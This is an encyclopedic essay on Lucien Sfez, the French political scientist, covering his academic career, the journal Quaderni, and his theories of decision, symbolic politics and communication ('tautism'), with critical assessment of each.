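# Lucien Sfez, French political scientist of decision, communication and technology

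## Training, university career and the founding of Quaderni

Lucien Sfez (1937–2018) was a French jurist and political scientist. He taught at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne and founded the journal *Quaderni* (Italian for "notebooks") in 1987. In the 1970s he argued against the idea that governments and large organisations decide rationally, then wrote about the images and rituals through which elected representatives claim to stand for a people. From the late 1980s he mainly criticised communication, which French politicians and managers had begun to treat as a cure for social division. In the 1990s he turned to the promises attached to new technologies, beginning with medicine. Throughout, he suspected that institutions which present themselves as rational depend on beliefs and stories they do not acknowledge.

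The French defence ministry library's catalogue entry for *Critique de la communication* (1990) describes Sfez as "juriste et politiste", a lawyer and political scientist. This combination is less unusual in France than elsewhere because political science there developed largely inside the law faculties. Emmanuel Taïeb and Étienne Candel, who now run *Quaderni*, describe the ideology he studied as one that had taken the form of administrative law and rule-bound bureaucracy. In *Fictions du pouvoir* (2020), they write that the messianic doctrines of the early twentieth century had given way to this quieter ideology, which officials could present as mere procedure. Sfez's legal background helps explain why he studied it, since someone trained only in the study of parties and elections might well have missed it.

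### How communication became a French discipline

Sfez came to communication from outside the academic discipline of that name, and in France the boundaries between disciplines are partly administrative. Universities share the choice of professors with a national council, now the Conseil National des Universités. The council sorts academics into numbered sections, broadly one per discipline, and each section judges the candidates in its field. In *Les sciences de l'information et de la communication* (1993), the Comité National d'Evaluation, the state body that then assessed universities, called the sections' opinions decisive both for recruitment and for the rest of a career. A section's approval does not guarantee a job. In 1992 the section for information and communication approved 38 people as professors, when universities had advertised eight chairs. Law and political science also have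 another route to a chair, the *agrégation du supérieur*, a national competition in which candidates give lessons before a jury.

This system disadvantages anyone whose subject has no section. In the late 1960s French universities were opening courses in journalism, advertising, documentation and film, and they needed teachers, whom they hired mostly at junior rank. These recruits risked having their careers stall, because the established sections took little interest in work at the edges of their disciplines. In the early 1970s a committee under Jean Meyriat, a specialist in documentation, took up their cause. Its members included the literature professor Robert Escarpit and the critic Roland Barthes. After several failed approaches, the committee succeeded when a decree of 28 January 1975 added a 52nd section, "information and communication sciences", to the council of the day. It later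 became the 71st section.

The new section had seven professors and fewer than twenty junior lecturers. Its name was a compromise. According to the Comité National d'Evaluation, the plural "sciences" and the pairing of two nouns suited several groups of specialists without committing any of them to the view that information and communication form a single object. The section nevertheless grew quickly, to 61 professors and 196 lecturers by January 1992.

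Many scholars stayed away from the new discipline. Boure (2006), in *L'Histoire des Sciences de l'Information et de la Communication*, mentions that the sociologist Jean Cazeneuve, who had done much to bring American media research to France, opposed its creation, while Pierre Bourdieu took no interest in it. Historians, political scientists and literary scholars who worked on communication often preferred to stay in their own disciplines. They argued that communication is an object of study with no scientific method of its own, that any science can study it with its existing tools, and that a scholar keeps his scientific standing only by staying attached to the discipline that qualified him. The committee came close to this view, concluding that the field did not, or did not yet, make up a discipline in the strict scientific sense. It advised the 71st section to spell out the criteria by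 which it judged research.

Institutionally, at least, Sfez was among those who stayed away. His research centre, his doctoral students and apparently his teaching programme remained in political science. He could probably have made a case for joining the 71st section. In February 1993 it adopted a text on its borders with its neighbours, in which it claimed the study of the communication processes that political actors set in motion. This was close to what he was doing.

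### The programme at Paris 1

By the academic year 1992–93, Paris 1 was offering a DEA, the one-year research diploma that then led to a doctorate, called "Communication, technologie et pouvoir" (communication, technology and power). In a 2002 article, Sfez gave his affiliation at Paris 1 under almost the same name, with "technologies" in the plural.

The education ministry did not class the diploma under information and communication. The Comité National d'Evaluation learned of it from the universities' answers to its own survey and listed it separately, with diplomas in film, linguistics and the sociology of communication. This is weak evidence of intellectual distance, because the committee warned that the ministry had never made its criteria explicit. According to an annex on the teaching of documentation, universities also sometimes chose a heading for tactical reasons or because of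 the original discipline of the person in charge. If a political scientist ran the diploma, that alone could explain its classification. Relations with the information and communication field were in any case good enough for the committee to consult Sfez, whom it thanks, as "université Paris I", among the people who helped with the evaluation.

Taïeb and Candel recall that Sfez lectured in a singular manner, like a man possessed by his subject. They also mention his passion for Port-Royal, the seventeenth-century abbey whose scholars wrote a famous treatise on logic, and for the historian Ernst Kantorowicz. Kantorowicz had shown how medieval and Tudor lawyers gave the king two bodies, one that dies and one that carries the office on to the next holder. Sfez also taught what he called the symbolic operation, the fusing of scattered images into a single one that can mobilise people. According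 to his successors, he used this material to recognise, in the present, the new clerics of the state and the imagination they put into making public policy look legitimate.

Paris 1 set up a centre for the study of administrative and political decision in 1992, in its political science department on the rue Cujas, according to the centre's entry in the national register of research units, the RNSR's *Centre de recherche et d'etudes sur la decision administrative et politique (CREDAP)* (2008). Sfez directed it from January 2000 to December 2005. He may also have directed it earlier, since the register lists directors only from 2000. The centre has since closed. Sfez had made his name with a book on decision about twenty years before it opened.

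The doctorates he supervised show how widely he let the subject range. All were in political science. Pierre Musso, later a philosopher and historian of technology, wrote his on the telecommunications network as an ideal in the thought of Henri de Saint-Simon, the early nineteenth-century prophet of industrial society. In its register of political science doctorates, Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne also names Sfez as supervisor of these three:

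- Séloua Boulbina (1998), on the political symbolism of President Mitterrand's *Grands Travaux*, the monumental building programme in Paris;
- David Forest (2002), on prophecy, utopia and ideology in talk about the future of the information society;
- Thomas Atenga (2004), on the repression of the written press in Cameroon and Gabon since 1990.

Atenga's topic, centred on censorship and the survival of regimes, is the exception. The others continue lines of work that Sfez had started. Forest went on to publish *Le Prophétisme communicationnel* in 2004, and by 2007 Musso was himself supervising theses at Paris 1, including one on the idea of the network in psychoanalysis.

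### Quaderni

Sfez founded *Quaderni* when communication was at the height of fashion. In the 1980s the French association of advertising agencies renamed itself an association of communication agencies, without changing its statutes. Public relations firms began to sell "corporate communication", and a European forecasting programme forecast that one job in three would be in the sector by 2000. Students poured into the new courses. Looking back in 1993, the Comité National d'Evaluation called communication an all-purpose concept and a new fetish of the social imagination. *Quaderni* had been based on nearly the same diagnosis for six years. The Comité was an official body with no stake in the journal, so its agreement carries some weight, but Sfez was among those it had consulted and some of the language may have come from him.

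The journal's subtitle uses the same three terms as the Paris 1 diploma: communication, technology and power. The Fondation Maison des sciences de l'homme (FMSH), a research foundation in Paris, states the journal's aims in a short presentation, *Quaderni* (2017). According to the presentation, communication has become "the new religion", present in the sciences, the media, politics and business. It emerged as a social value only in response to the fragmentation of society, politics and science. The journal aims to bring the uses of communication to light and distinguish between them, and the presentation explicitly rules out rejecting communication altogether.

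Taïeb and Candel's foreword to the hundredth issue has a different emphasis. It describes communication and technology as the cult objects of a state religion and the last resources of a cornered state apparatus. The two editors argue that governments present them as simple tools, but that they are ideology and spread the state's story about itself. Like the foundation, they deny any hostility to technology as such, an attitude Sfez considered reactionary. The journal aimed to show how people had developed beliefs and prophecies about machines until the machines seemed able to settle persistent political problems. Both texts come from friends of the journal and describe only its intention, but they agree on what it was.

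The range of subjects was very wide. Taïeb and Candel list as "myths" that *Quaderni* had examined, among others:

- conviviality, and cultural policy with its "romantic" ministry;
- evaluation in the name of efficiency, and the many reforms of the state;
- the hidden power that conspiracy theorists place behind the visible one;
- *télématique*, the French coinage for the marriage of computing and telecommunications, which later became "the digital";
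- the good health of the planet.

The last item shows a weakness in the vocabulary. They write that ecological discourse passed for natural more easily because its subject was nature, and that it brought anxieties and disaster scenarios with it. That may be so, but measurements also support concern about the climate, more than they support belief in the magic of administrative simplification. Classing both as "myth" describes how a discourse circulates but leaves open whether it is right, which is a significant omission for a journal that set out to sort good uses from bad ones.

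Marc Chopplet, a member of the editorial committee, reviewed thirty years of the journal's themed issues for the same anniversary number, Quaderni's *Technologies et jeux de pouvoir* (2020). He found that early technological utopias had given way to the dystopias of science fiction, crafted political stories to fragments of narrative, and conspiracy fictions to fake news, until fiction seemed to have contaminated all of politics. The journal had followed these changes in urban policy, ecology, cinema and teaching as well as the media.

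*Quaderni* also brought together people from different sections, which the discipline's sections themselves did badly. In 2017 the FMSH still listed Sfez first among those responsible for the journal, followed by Jean-Marc Vernier. The longer lists below them included the philosopher Anne Cauquelin, the anthropologist Georges Balandier and the political scientist Donatella della Porta. Although Sfez was an outsider to the discipline of communication, the lists also included a good many of its established scholars, such as Pierre Moeglin, Yves Winkin and Pascal Durand.

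The hundredth issue, dated winter 2019–20, was also a tribute to Sfez, the journal's founder, who had died in 2018. It opens with a homage by Musso and a personal testimony by the media scholar Daniel Dayan. By then the editorial committee had entrusted the journal to two academics in Lyon: Taïeb, a political scientist at Sciences Po Lyon who had already sat on the committee, and Candel, of Université Lyon 3, who works on digital media.

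### Main books

Sfez revised his books heavily, so the date on a copy can mislead. The 1992 *Critique de la décision* is the fourth edition, revised and enlarged, of a book from 1973, and it includes revisions he made after he had become a critic of communication. The 1990 *Critique de la communication*, at 520 pages, is also a recast and enlarged version. The original dates from 1988, the year Durand (2009) gives in *Pathologies sociales de la communication*. Durand treats the book, the 1993 dictionary and *Technique et idéologie* as successive stages of one project.

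Sfez edited the *Dictionnaire critique de la communication* (1993), a collective work and easily his largest publication, at 1,780 pages in two volumes. The first volume covers basic data and operational theories, and the second covers communication and society as well as fields of application.

| First edition | Title | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | *Critique de la décision* (Critique of Decision) | Fourth edition, revised and enlarged, 1992 |
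| 1978 | *L'Enfer et le paradis* (Hell and Paradise) | |
| 1988 | *Critique de la communication* (Critique of Communication) | Recast and enlarged, 1990 |
| 1993 | *Dictionnaire critique de la communication* (Critical Dictionary of Communication), two volumes, as editor | |
| 1995 | *La Santé parfaite* (Perfect Health) | |
| 2002 | *Technique et idéologie* (Technology and Ideology) | |

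## The 1970s books on decision and political symbolism

*Critique de la décision* (1973) began with the question of where administrative decisions come from and who really takes them. Sfez had in mind decisions that residents then have to arrange their lives around, such as building the RER, the express railway that crosses Paris and its suburbs, or drawing up a master plan for the region. He recounted in *Réflexions pour les lecteurs de « Critique communiste »*, a letter he sent to a Trotskyist review some six years later, that neither the American theories of decision nor their French imitations satisfied him. All of them assumed a free, fully informed person who picks the best option, puts it in writing and blames outside constraints for whatever goes wrong. Decision-makers seemed to see themselves this way too.

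### The four elements of monorationality

Sfez called this model monorationality and attributed it to Descartes. Its four elements are linearity, progress, efficiency-profit and normality. Sfez restated them, with an objection to each, in *À la recherche des multirationalités contemporaines*, an essay he wrote after the financial crisis of 2008–09.

Linearity concerns the order of events. A person conceives a project or desire (C), deliberates (d), decides (D) and executes (E):

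C → d → D → E

The two middle steps hold the desire back and make it acceptable to reason. On this model, any other sequence is an illness of the will. A person who never reaches execution has only a passing wish, or velleity. One who skips the middle steps and goes straight to execution behaves like a beast, and one who stops after deliberating suffers from what Sfez calls aberrant intellectualism.

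He accepted that the chain fits some simple situations, but thought these were a tiny fraction of the whole. He objected that people arrange separate moments in a line and then mistake this order for causality. He replaced the chain with the system, which the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had defined in 1950 as a complex of interacting elements. In a system, the relations between the parts matter more than the number of parts. If a family with four children loses two, the other two still have relations with each other and with their parents.

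Sfez saw progress as linearity applied to history. He argued that since the Enlightenment, Europeans have tied reason, nature and science so closely to progress that hardly anyone questions the connection, and that they have fought "wars of liberation" and exploited both people and nature in the name of progress. He considered ecologists the main critics of progress, but warned them against simply demanding that it stop or go backwards. Reversing progress, in his view, would still treat history as a line, much as the film *Planet of the Apes* keeps the same hierarchy when it puts apes in power and humans in cages.

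In the efficiency-profit element, rational behaviour means getting the most satisfaction for the least effort, and a rational organisation is one that makes a profit. Sfez objected that this tacitly joins a supposedly eternal reason to expected profit, which depends on a particular kind of society. He also asked whom the efficiency serves, and for what. An economist could correctly reply that efficiency is only meant to rank the means to a given end, but Sfez's point still holds, because an administration that talks only about means has usually settled the ends without discussing them.

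Sfez objected that the idea of normality is circular. A normal action obeys a law, but the law may be no more than a generalisation from average behaviour. He traced the ambiguity to two roots, the Latin *norma*, a carpenter's square, and the Greek *nomos*, law. He wrongly derived "anomaly" from *nomos*. It comes from a Greek word for uneven, and the philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem, whom Sfez cites a few lines later, had warned against this confusion. The mistake does not affect the point he took from Canguilhem, that a species needs physiological variety in order to adapt. From Michel Foucault he took the claim that a political system creates the division between reason and madness.

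He then went further, saying that treatment should attack the patient's idea of normality, since the normal state is anxiety and variability. This is a strange standard for anyone whose illness is painful. His political example is also weak. He wrote that people who call terrorism abnormal condemn it without analysing it, and so hinder its eradication, but a government can both condemn terrorism and analyse it.

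### One rationality repeated, or several?

American theorists of organisations had already noticed that large firms do not decide like a single person. Herbert Simon, Richard Cyert and James March studied firms as collections of departments, each with its own aims. The marketing department, for example, may want something that the personnel department cannot accept, though both should serve the same company policy. Sfez granted that this explained some of the hesitations of firms and public bodies. He called the result juxtaposed rationalities, and argued that it left the Cartesian model intact because the departments had different aims but the same kind of rationality. Each still followed its own line from conception to execution, believed in progress, counted costs and had its norm.

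Sfez used "multirationality" to mean the coexistence, at different levels, of incompatible rationalities. It requires dropping all four elements, because if only some are dropped, the rest come back. He thought this had happened to Simon, to the American political scientist Charles Lindblom and to Michel Crozier, the leading French sociologist of organisations. He complained that Crozier's followers denied that multirationality existed because they could not tell it from juxtaposed rationalities.

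Cyert and March had already described the firm as a coalition whose members want conflicting things, and which gets by without reconciling them by attending to one goal at a time. So Sfez was not the first to find incompatible aims inside one organisation. His claim to originality rests on the four elements, and there his opponents had moved further than he acknowledged. Simon's manager accepts the first option that is good enough instead of seeking maximum satisfaction. In 1972, a year before *Critique de la décision*, March and two colleagues published a model that keeps very little of the line from C to E. In it, problems, solutions and participants drift through an organisation more or less independently, and a decision happens when they meet.

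The levels Sfez offered as illustration do not help his case much either. He borrowed nine from the economist Kenneth Boulding, from fixed structures such as the solar system, through clocks, self-regulating mechanisms, cells and animals, to human beings, societies and whatever remains unexplained. He took three from the biologist François Jacob, from rigid heredity, through the nervous system and learning, to relations between organisms. These levels differ, but descriptions of them are compatible, since a dog obeys the same physics as a clock. They therefore do not show that two ministries reason incompatibly, which would take a different kind of evidence.

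Sfez later conceded much of this. In the same essay, he wrote that thinking in terms of multirationality is probably not enough, because each subsystem could still go on working "en 'mono'", the same feature he had used to distinguish juxtaposed rationalities.

### Global warming and the financial crisis

Sfez cited the dispute over the cause of global warming as proof that contradictions between rationalities can be insurmountable. He set 2,000 geophysicists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), who attribute it to human emissions of carbon dioxide, against the earth scientists Claude Allègre and Vincent Courtillot, who said the opposite. He gave the biologist Henri Atlan a third position. He concluded that politicians are powerless before such differences.

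The example does not show what Sfez wanted. People can disagree about the cause of a measured trend while sharing every standard for settling the question, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Nor do the camps represent different sciences, since Courtillot is himself a geophysicist. Courtillot argued from temperature records and correlations with solar activity, which climate scientists also use and could check. Atlan comes closer to what Sfez needed, because he doubted how far anyone can validate a climate model when several models fit the same limited data. But that too is a familiar problem of scientific method, and researchers can reduce it with more data and independent lines of evidence.

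In 2021 the IPCC called it unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, and estimated that natural factors had contributed close to nothing since the late nineteenth century. Sfez wrote before that assessment, but the evidence for human causation was already strong, and he presented the opposing camps as equally credible. Political action has remained slow since, which suggests that disagreement among scientists was never the main obstacle. Governments that accept the same science still disagree about who should pay and how much weight to give the future. That kind of conflict over ends would have been a better example for him.

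In his account of the financial crisis, Sfez argued that governments, in the name of tolerance, had let every rationality run without supervision. Even the most serious banks then followed profit alone and speculated on things that did not exist. The American subprime crisis spread to the rest of the world, and one group's profit became a catastrophe for everyone else. Sfez called this a crisis of multirationality, but added that, despite the appearance of many rationalities, a single one, speculative profit, had beaten the others. The account is thin as economic history, but it shows how far he had moved since 1973, when he treated monorationality mainly as a mistaken picture of how people decide. He now described it as a real force that had prevailed.

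### How a decision emerges: overcoding

If no sovereign decider begins the process, something else has to explain why decisions occur. In his letter, Sfez described a decision as a compromise between forces that is never an average of their positions or what anyone first intended. It can emerge only if the final statement links the codes of several groups of actors. He called this linking overcoding (*surcodage*) and concluded that no decision has a single author.

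The RER provides a simplified illustration, though not one of Sfez's own. Suppose that transport engineers worry about overcrowded lines, planners want to connect new towns, and the finance ministry wants a return on its money. "A fast link between the suburbs and the centre" can satisfy all of them. The engineers understand it as extra capacity, the planners as a framework for growth, and the ministry as hours of travel saved. Each group keeps its own code. The resulting railway may be one that none of them would have designed, and there is no good answer to the question of which group decided on it.

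Overcoding is a useful way to look at large public projects, and it explains why their official justifications are often so vague. But any project that goes ahead must, almost by definition, have brought enough groups together. Unless a researcher can predict which statement will do so, overcoding may be little more than another name for success. The idea also makes it hard to assign responsibility, even though someone signs the order and someone could have refused, however many codes the text links.

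Sfez reported that decision-makers rejected the book because they disliked being told they were ineffective, and that scholars resisted its mixture of sociology, political science, psychoanalysis and structuralism. Both explanations flatter him, and by 1978 the powerful seemed quite ready to disclaim their power. On 1 and 2 December of that year, he brought together business leaders, senior officials, local politicians, journalists and academics to discuss decision and power in France. Lavoisier's summary of the resulting volume, *Décision et pouvoir dans la société française*, describes the outcome as a surprise. Journalists said they were outside power, industrialists and European technocrats hid behind international constraints, and local politicians complained that the state left them no power. These responses are consistent with the idea that decisions have no single author, but also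 with a wish to avoid responsibility for them.

### Why representation survives its critics

*L'Enfer et le Paradis* (1978), subtitled a critique of political theology, extends Sfez's argument about the decider to the elected representative. Both speak for others and overestimate what they control. Critics from Rousseau to Marx had argued that representative government was distant and hierarchical, and that it failed to express the will of those below. Sfez thought these criticisms were sound, and asked why the system nevertheless carries on from day to day.

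Sfez's answer was symbolic politics. He argued that political representation is too abstract to move people, so it depends on images and unifying rituals, though it officially has no place for them. Novelists, historians, anthropologists and scientists supply the images: the festival, the society of equals, the great scenes of French history, the catastrophe predicted by science. Planners and politicians then use them. Sfez's best example is the new town with an agora meant for festivity, built on a concrete deck where nobody goes.

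Images of this kind haunt people but do not necessarily unite them. When the images are not enough, the symbolic operation has to fuse people together. De Gaulle, speaking from his hill as if from eternity, did this for the right, and the communion of militants in a radiant future did it for the left. Sfez placed the two on the same ground, though he did not consider them equivalent, because their aims, memories and contents diverge deeply. He also counted two fashionable reforms as symbolic remedies, "participation" for liberal bureaucracy and workers' self-management for the bureaucracy of the left.

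The concept of overcoding connects the two books. A representative succeeds by finding an image that overcodes the different opinions of an audience, just as a decision-maker succeeds by finding a statement that overcodes the interests of several groups. Usually neither knows how this works. Sfez argued that the gap between what people believe about representation and what it does is what sustains it. He disapproved of this, calling it mystification, and said that critics would achieve nothing by using the symbolic order against representation, since that order sustains it.

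He traced the arrangement to Port-Royal, whose logicians had developed a theory of the sign and a theory of the symbol together, each supporting the other, within a strict hierarchy. God, who is indisputably present as symbol but absent as representation, holds the system in balance. The Catholic mass illustrates this, since the bread stands for a body that nobody sees but that believers hold to be there. Sfez saw a similar relation between an elected assembly and "the people".

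Later thinkers tried to escape representation but failed. Rousseau wanted to return corrupted signs to a natural origin. Marx wanted to reconcile society with itself by breaking the anonymous signs that capital produces. Sfez admired Marx's critique of capital but thought the communist society Marx envisioned already contained the seeds of a new representative system. He added that self-managed groups also contain the seeds of elites and hierarchy.

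The comparison is suggestive, but the historical claim is harder to accept. Sfez said that the Port-Royal model persists through "a sort of internal reproduction", but this does not explain why it persists. He admitted that he chose Port-Royal partly because historians know its century well, and he offered it as a relevant explanation, not an ultimate one. Britain and the United States built durable representative governments in largely Protestant cultures, where the Catholic theology of presence had little authority. Either the matrix is much broader than Port-Royal, or representation does not depend on it.

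*La politique symbolique* (Presses universitaires de France, 1993) appears to be the same book as *L'Enfer et le Paradis* (1978) under a new title. It came out in the paperback series Quadrige, which consists largely of reissues, and its title is the name of the 1978 book's central concept. Sfez also cites the conclusion of *La politique symbolique* for the theme of fragmented power, which he had treated in the final chapter of *L'Enfer et le Paradis*.

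### The exchange with Jean-Pierre Garnier

Sfez explained both books in a letter replying to Jean-Pierre Garnier, a Marxist critic of urban planning, who had attacked *L'Enfer et le Paradis* in no. 27 of *Critique communiste*, the theoretical review of the Ligue communiste révolutionnaire. No. 27 came out in 1979, after the January–February number, since Artous and Ollivier's *A trop vouloir prouver* responds to that number in its pages. It preceded no. 29, which Contretemps' archive of the review dates to September. Sfez's reply, in no. 30, dates from the last months of 1979 or the very beginning of 1980, because it opens with a quotation from October 1979, and Masson and Sohn's *Le PCF et les intellectuels après le Conseil national, la normalisation ?*, in the next number, looks back on a Communist Party meeting of February 1980.

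Sfez called Garnier's portrait of him and his work a little reckless and declined to argue about persons. Garnier's article *Faux prophètes et bons apôtres*, published one issue before his attack, does not mention Sfez but shows the political distance between the two. In it, Garnier examined the residents' committees, user groups and local associations that had sprung up in France over the previous decade, and concluded that so far they had helped to reproduce capitalist relations of production. Municipal action groups that began by denouncing the authorities were now running town halls, and former Maoists who had once occupied empty housing were selling their experience to the planners. He argued that decentralisation would give this new middle class a share of minor powers, while the strategic decisions stayed at the top.

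Garnier drew on Sfez's 1978 colloquium, where an interior ministry official had warned that an omnipotent state could become impotent if nobody curbed centralisation. Garnier took this as an admission that the state meant to shed some tasks to keep control.

Sfez put his hopes in much the same movements. In his reply, he wrote that politics is now everywhere, in sexuality, art, science, prisons and leisure as much as in parliament. He called this dispersal *politique éclatée*. Small groups concerned with ecology, culture, local life or identity, along with class struggle, produce a disorder that the state increasingly struggles to manage. He compared the groups to little gods, less harmful than big ones, and took Italy as his example. He thought a real democracy might consist of a loose confederation of small groups, linked to larger organisations that the groups would limit and correct.

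Sfez also repeated a provocation that he recalled making in 1972, that the left's rationality was as linear, progressive, profit-minded and normalising as the right's. The only difference he would admit was that the Common Programme, agreed that year by Socialists and Communists, would impose the values of existing society by authority, while the government imposed them flexibly. He summed up those values as "travail, famille, patrie" (work, family, fatherland), the motto of the Vichy regime. The charge is partly right, since both camps believed in growth and in planning by experts. But the programme also promised to nationalise banks and large industrial groups, and ownership bears directly on Sfez's own question of whom efficiency serves.

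Sfez argued that Marxists in general, in their theories of reproduction, dwell so much on what stays the same that they miss fundamental change, and that they describe capital as so adaptable that nothing could ever be turned against it. This criticism fits Garnier's article fairly well, although Garnier urged revolutionaries to take part in the new struggles and expose their logic. Garnier had the stronger factual case. He named organisations and traced what had become of them, while Sfez offered a general impression of Italy and conceded that the link between small groups and large ones was still poorly thought out. The decentralisation laws that the left passed after winning power in 1981 also went in the direction Garnier had predicted. The two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both saw the right's "participation" and the left's self-management as versions of the same remedy,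 and neither expected it to work.

Sfez later lost his confidence in the little gods. In the essay he wrote after the financial crisis, he argues that when incompatible rationalities leave governments unable to act, the result is at least indecision, and eventually anarchy and chaos. He calls this result *politique éclatée*.

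## The critique of communication and his place in French communication studies

In the 1970s Sfez argued that images and rituals make up for what elected representatives cannot do. A decade later he thought the images had lost their effect, and in *Critique de la communication* (1988) he described communication as their replacement.

Sfez summarized the argument in *Informação, saber e comunicação*, a lecture he gave in Rio de Janeiro in October 1996. People talk about communication most, he argued, when their society no longer knows how to communicate with itself. Democratic Athens did not need the word, because political friendship (*philia*) already held the city together, and Christianity later did the same on a larger scale. God, History, Equality, the Nation and Liberty then gave people a way to find their place in the world and act in it. When these faded, specialists confined to ever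 narrower fields still needed something to connect them. Communication took on this role as a new theology, although the technology it relied on had helped cause the fragmentation.

Sfez found even the phrase "communication society" empty. Every society communicates, so the phrase doesn't distinguish one society from another.

The account fits French politics fairly well. As Durand observes, politicians and editorial writers came to blame strikes, resistance to reforms and even a lost European referendum on a "communication deficit", which assumes that anyone who understood a policy would support it. The historical half of the account is weaker, because Sfez never established that there was a time when people communicated well enough not to worry about it. Athenians argued constantly about rhetoric, and Plato worried in the *Phaedrus* about what writing would do to knowledge. The friendship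 Sfez admired also excluded women, slaves and foreigners.

### Machine, organism, Frankenstein

Sfez distinguished three models of communication and gave each a preposition. In the first, representation, whose metaphor is the machine, people communicate *with* a tool. A sender puts a meaning into a message, a channel carries it, and a receiver takes it in. Sender, channel and receiver remain distinct, and the world the message describes exists independently of them. In a review of the Spanish edition, *Crítica de la comunicación*, F. Sierra associates this "billiard logic" with Descartes. One ball strikes and moves another, but neither becomes part of the other. The American political scientist Harold Lasswell's formula for studying the media (who says what, to whom, through which channel, with what effect) is a good example of the model. So is a conventional theatre, where spectators know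 they are watching a show and can clap or boo.

In expression, whose metaphor is the organism, people live *in* a world they are part of. Sender and receiver shape each other, and neither comes first. A message's meaning depends on their relationship and shared memories, so the message has no fixed content that could be sent on its own. The philosophical source is Spinoza, for whom individual things express the one substance they belong to. Sfez's examples include Rousseau's public festival and the experimental theatre that mixed actors and spectators.

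Sfez did not consider either model mistaken. Representation alone multiplies signs until they are no longer connected to the people they stand for, while expression alone becomes chaotic. Each makes up for the other's limits, as they had in symbolic politics, provided that people can still tell the two apart.

Sfez called the third model of communication confusion and took Frankenstein as its metaphor, because people now exist *by* the machine they have made. Sender and receiver become interchangeable, nobody can say where a message began, and messages refer only to other messages. To explain how this happens, he drew on Ludwig Feuerbach, the nineteenth-century critic of religion, who held that humans invent God and then believe that God produced them. Sfez thought that television viewers and computer users similarly lend their faculties to a machine and receive them back as if from a technological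 heaven.

Nunes Larangeira (2008) explains in *Lucien Sfez e a tecnologia vista como narrativa*, the introduction to an interview with Sfez, that four "technologies of the spirit" sustain the confusion. The network keeps messages circulating, paradox lets a thing be both one thing and another, simulation detaches images from anything outside them, and interaction closes the circle.

### Artificial intelligence and cognitive science

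Artificial intelligence falls under more than one of Sfez's models. In his short paperback *La communication* (2004), he placed it under representation, next to the billiard ball. Sierra names Herbert Simon and Allen Newell among the researchers discussed in the larger book. Their programs fit under representation because they applied explicit rules to symbols that stood for things. Sfez classed connectionism, which uses networks of simple units that adjust their links to one another, as expressive. He did not believe that computers think, but he also rejected the view of Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technology, that they only carry out calculations a human has imposed on them. He wrote that their operations could take unpredictable turns, and that these could stimulate human reflection.

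He was much harsher on cognitive science, which he put under confusion. Pech Salvador explains the reasoning in *Del tautismo y la comunicación en la era Frankenstein*, a review of the Spanish translation. Cognitive scientists model the brain on the computer, forget that human beings designed the computer, and present its workings as the pattern of all thought. In Sfez's view, they end up repeating their starting assumptions. He found a "surprising confirmation" in *The Second Self* (1984). In that book, the American sociologist Sherry Turkle studied how children and adults deal with computers and found that they credited the machine with beliefs, desires and an identity.

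The charge of circularity is too hasty. A psychologist who borrows a model from a machine can still compare the errors and reaction times it predicts with those of real people, and abandon it if they differ. Sfez also invoked the Vienna Circle, the philosophers who held that propositions of logic and mathematics are tautologies and teach us nothing about reality. That may be true of the formulas cognitive scientists use, but not of their claims about memory or vision. Many of the children Turkle interviewed decided that people differ from computers because people have feelings, so they still made the distinction that Sfez thought had disappeared.

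### From confusion to tautism

Tautism is Sfez's name for communication that refers only to itself and in which people mistake representations for reality. He formed the word from "tautology" and "autism", and wanted it to suggest totality as well. He derived the concept from the confusion of the first two models, using three degrees of reality. The first degree is raw facts, which nobody can access. Senders produce the second by selecting and framing, and receivers produce the third by interpreting what reaches them. In tautism, people mistake the second and third degrees for the first.

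Sfez's best media example is a visit by Pope John Paul II to communist Poland. The crowd touched the Pope's robe and shed its fear together, with the police close by and the Red Army not far off. Sfez called this a real communion, because there were only two parties, the actor and the audience, and both were present in the same place. Families around the world watched the trip on television and also felt that they were taking part. But a third party had framed the picture, chosen the moment and added a commentary, so these families were watching a representation, which they experienced as expression.

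Sfez argues that viewers who forget the intermediaries have no reason to check a broadcast against anything outside it, so they take repetition as proof. Newspapers refer to television, and television channels refer to one another or to a single source such as CNN. Each household believes it is in contact with all the others, although in his view it is in contact only with itself.

The first step of this argument, that television viewers confuse representation with expression, is open to doubt. Sfez said in the same lecture that "we know well" that only electronics connects us to a distant event. He compared live television to a stereo recording, which seems to put listeners in the middle of the orchestra even though they know that engineers assembled it piece by piece. But a listener who knows this enjoys the illusion without believing it. If television viewers are in the same position,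 they have not confused representation with expression. Daniel Dayan and Elihu Katz argued in *Media Events* (1992) that people watching great ceremonies at home can take part in them in a real, though different, way.

"Tautology" is a doubtful word here too. Sfez gave it the logicians' meaning, a proposition true by its form alone, but also explained it as "I repeat, therefore I prove". A report repeated a hundred times is still a claim about the world that may be false, so repetition does not make it a tautology in the logicians' sense.

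### What would count as evidence?

Some parts of the thesis can be tested. In 1977 the American psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before, which gives some support to Sfez's "I repeat, therefore I prove". Circularity among the media can also be measured. Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud compared what French news outlets published online in 2013 and found that only about a third of the content was original. Sfez also said that opinion polls usually create the event they are meant to describe, which a researcher could examine by showing poll results to some voters and not to others.

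None of this would show that a society is tautistic. In a tautistic society, outside facts would no longer correct the circuit. In December 1989 French television and newspapers repeated reports of thousands of dead in the Romanian city of Timişoara, with pictures of bodies that came from a paupers' cemetery. Sfez's theory describes that coverage very well. Within weeks, however, journalists had exposed the error, which could not have happened in a closed circuit. A defender could answer that the exposure was just another media event, but then it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

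Sfez's examples mostly concern exposure. He described an American child who spends seven hours a day in front of the television and five on the telephone, then uses a computer, and he saw France going the same way with the hundred thousand computers that Laurent Fabius, prime minister in the mid-1980s, put into schools. These figures don't show what the child takes to be real. Sfez had begun the lecture by describing a more capable receiver, who must know the language and something of the subject for a message to mean anything, and who interprets it in light of earlier experience. It is unclear how this person becomes the passive captive he describes a few pages later. He may have meant only that the ideology of communication treats people as passive, which is a more modest and more plausible claim.

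By 2007 Sfez himself was playing down the power of communication technologies. He told Nunes Larangeira that interactivity was a sales argument marketers had invented for computers, and that fifteen years later it had produced no social effect. He added that Nicolas Sarkozy had won the French presidency despite attacks from blogs. This is hard to reconcile with the 1996 lecture, where Sfez spoke of the "totalitarian" domination of the new communication technologies and called tautism an absolute evil.

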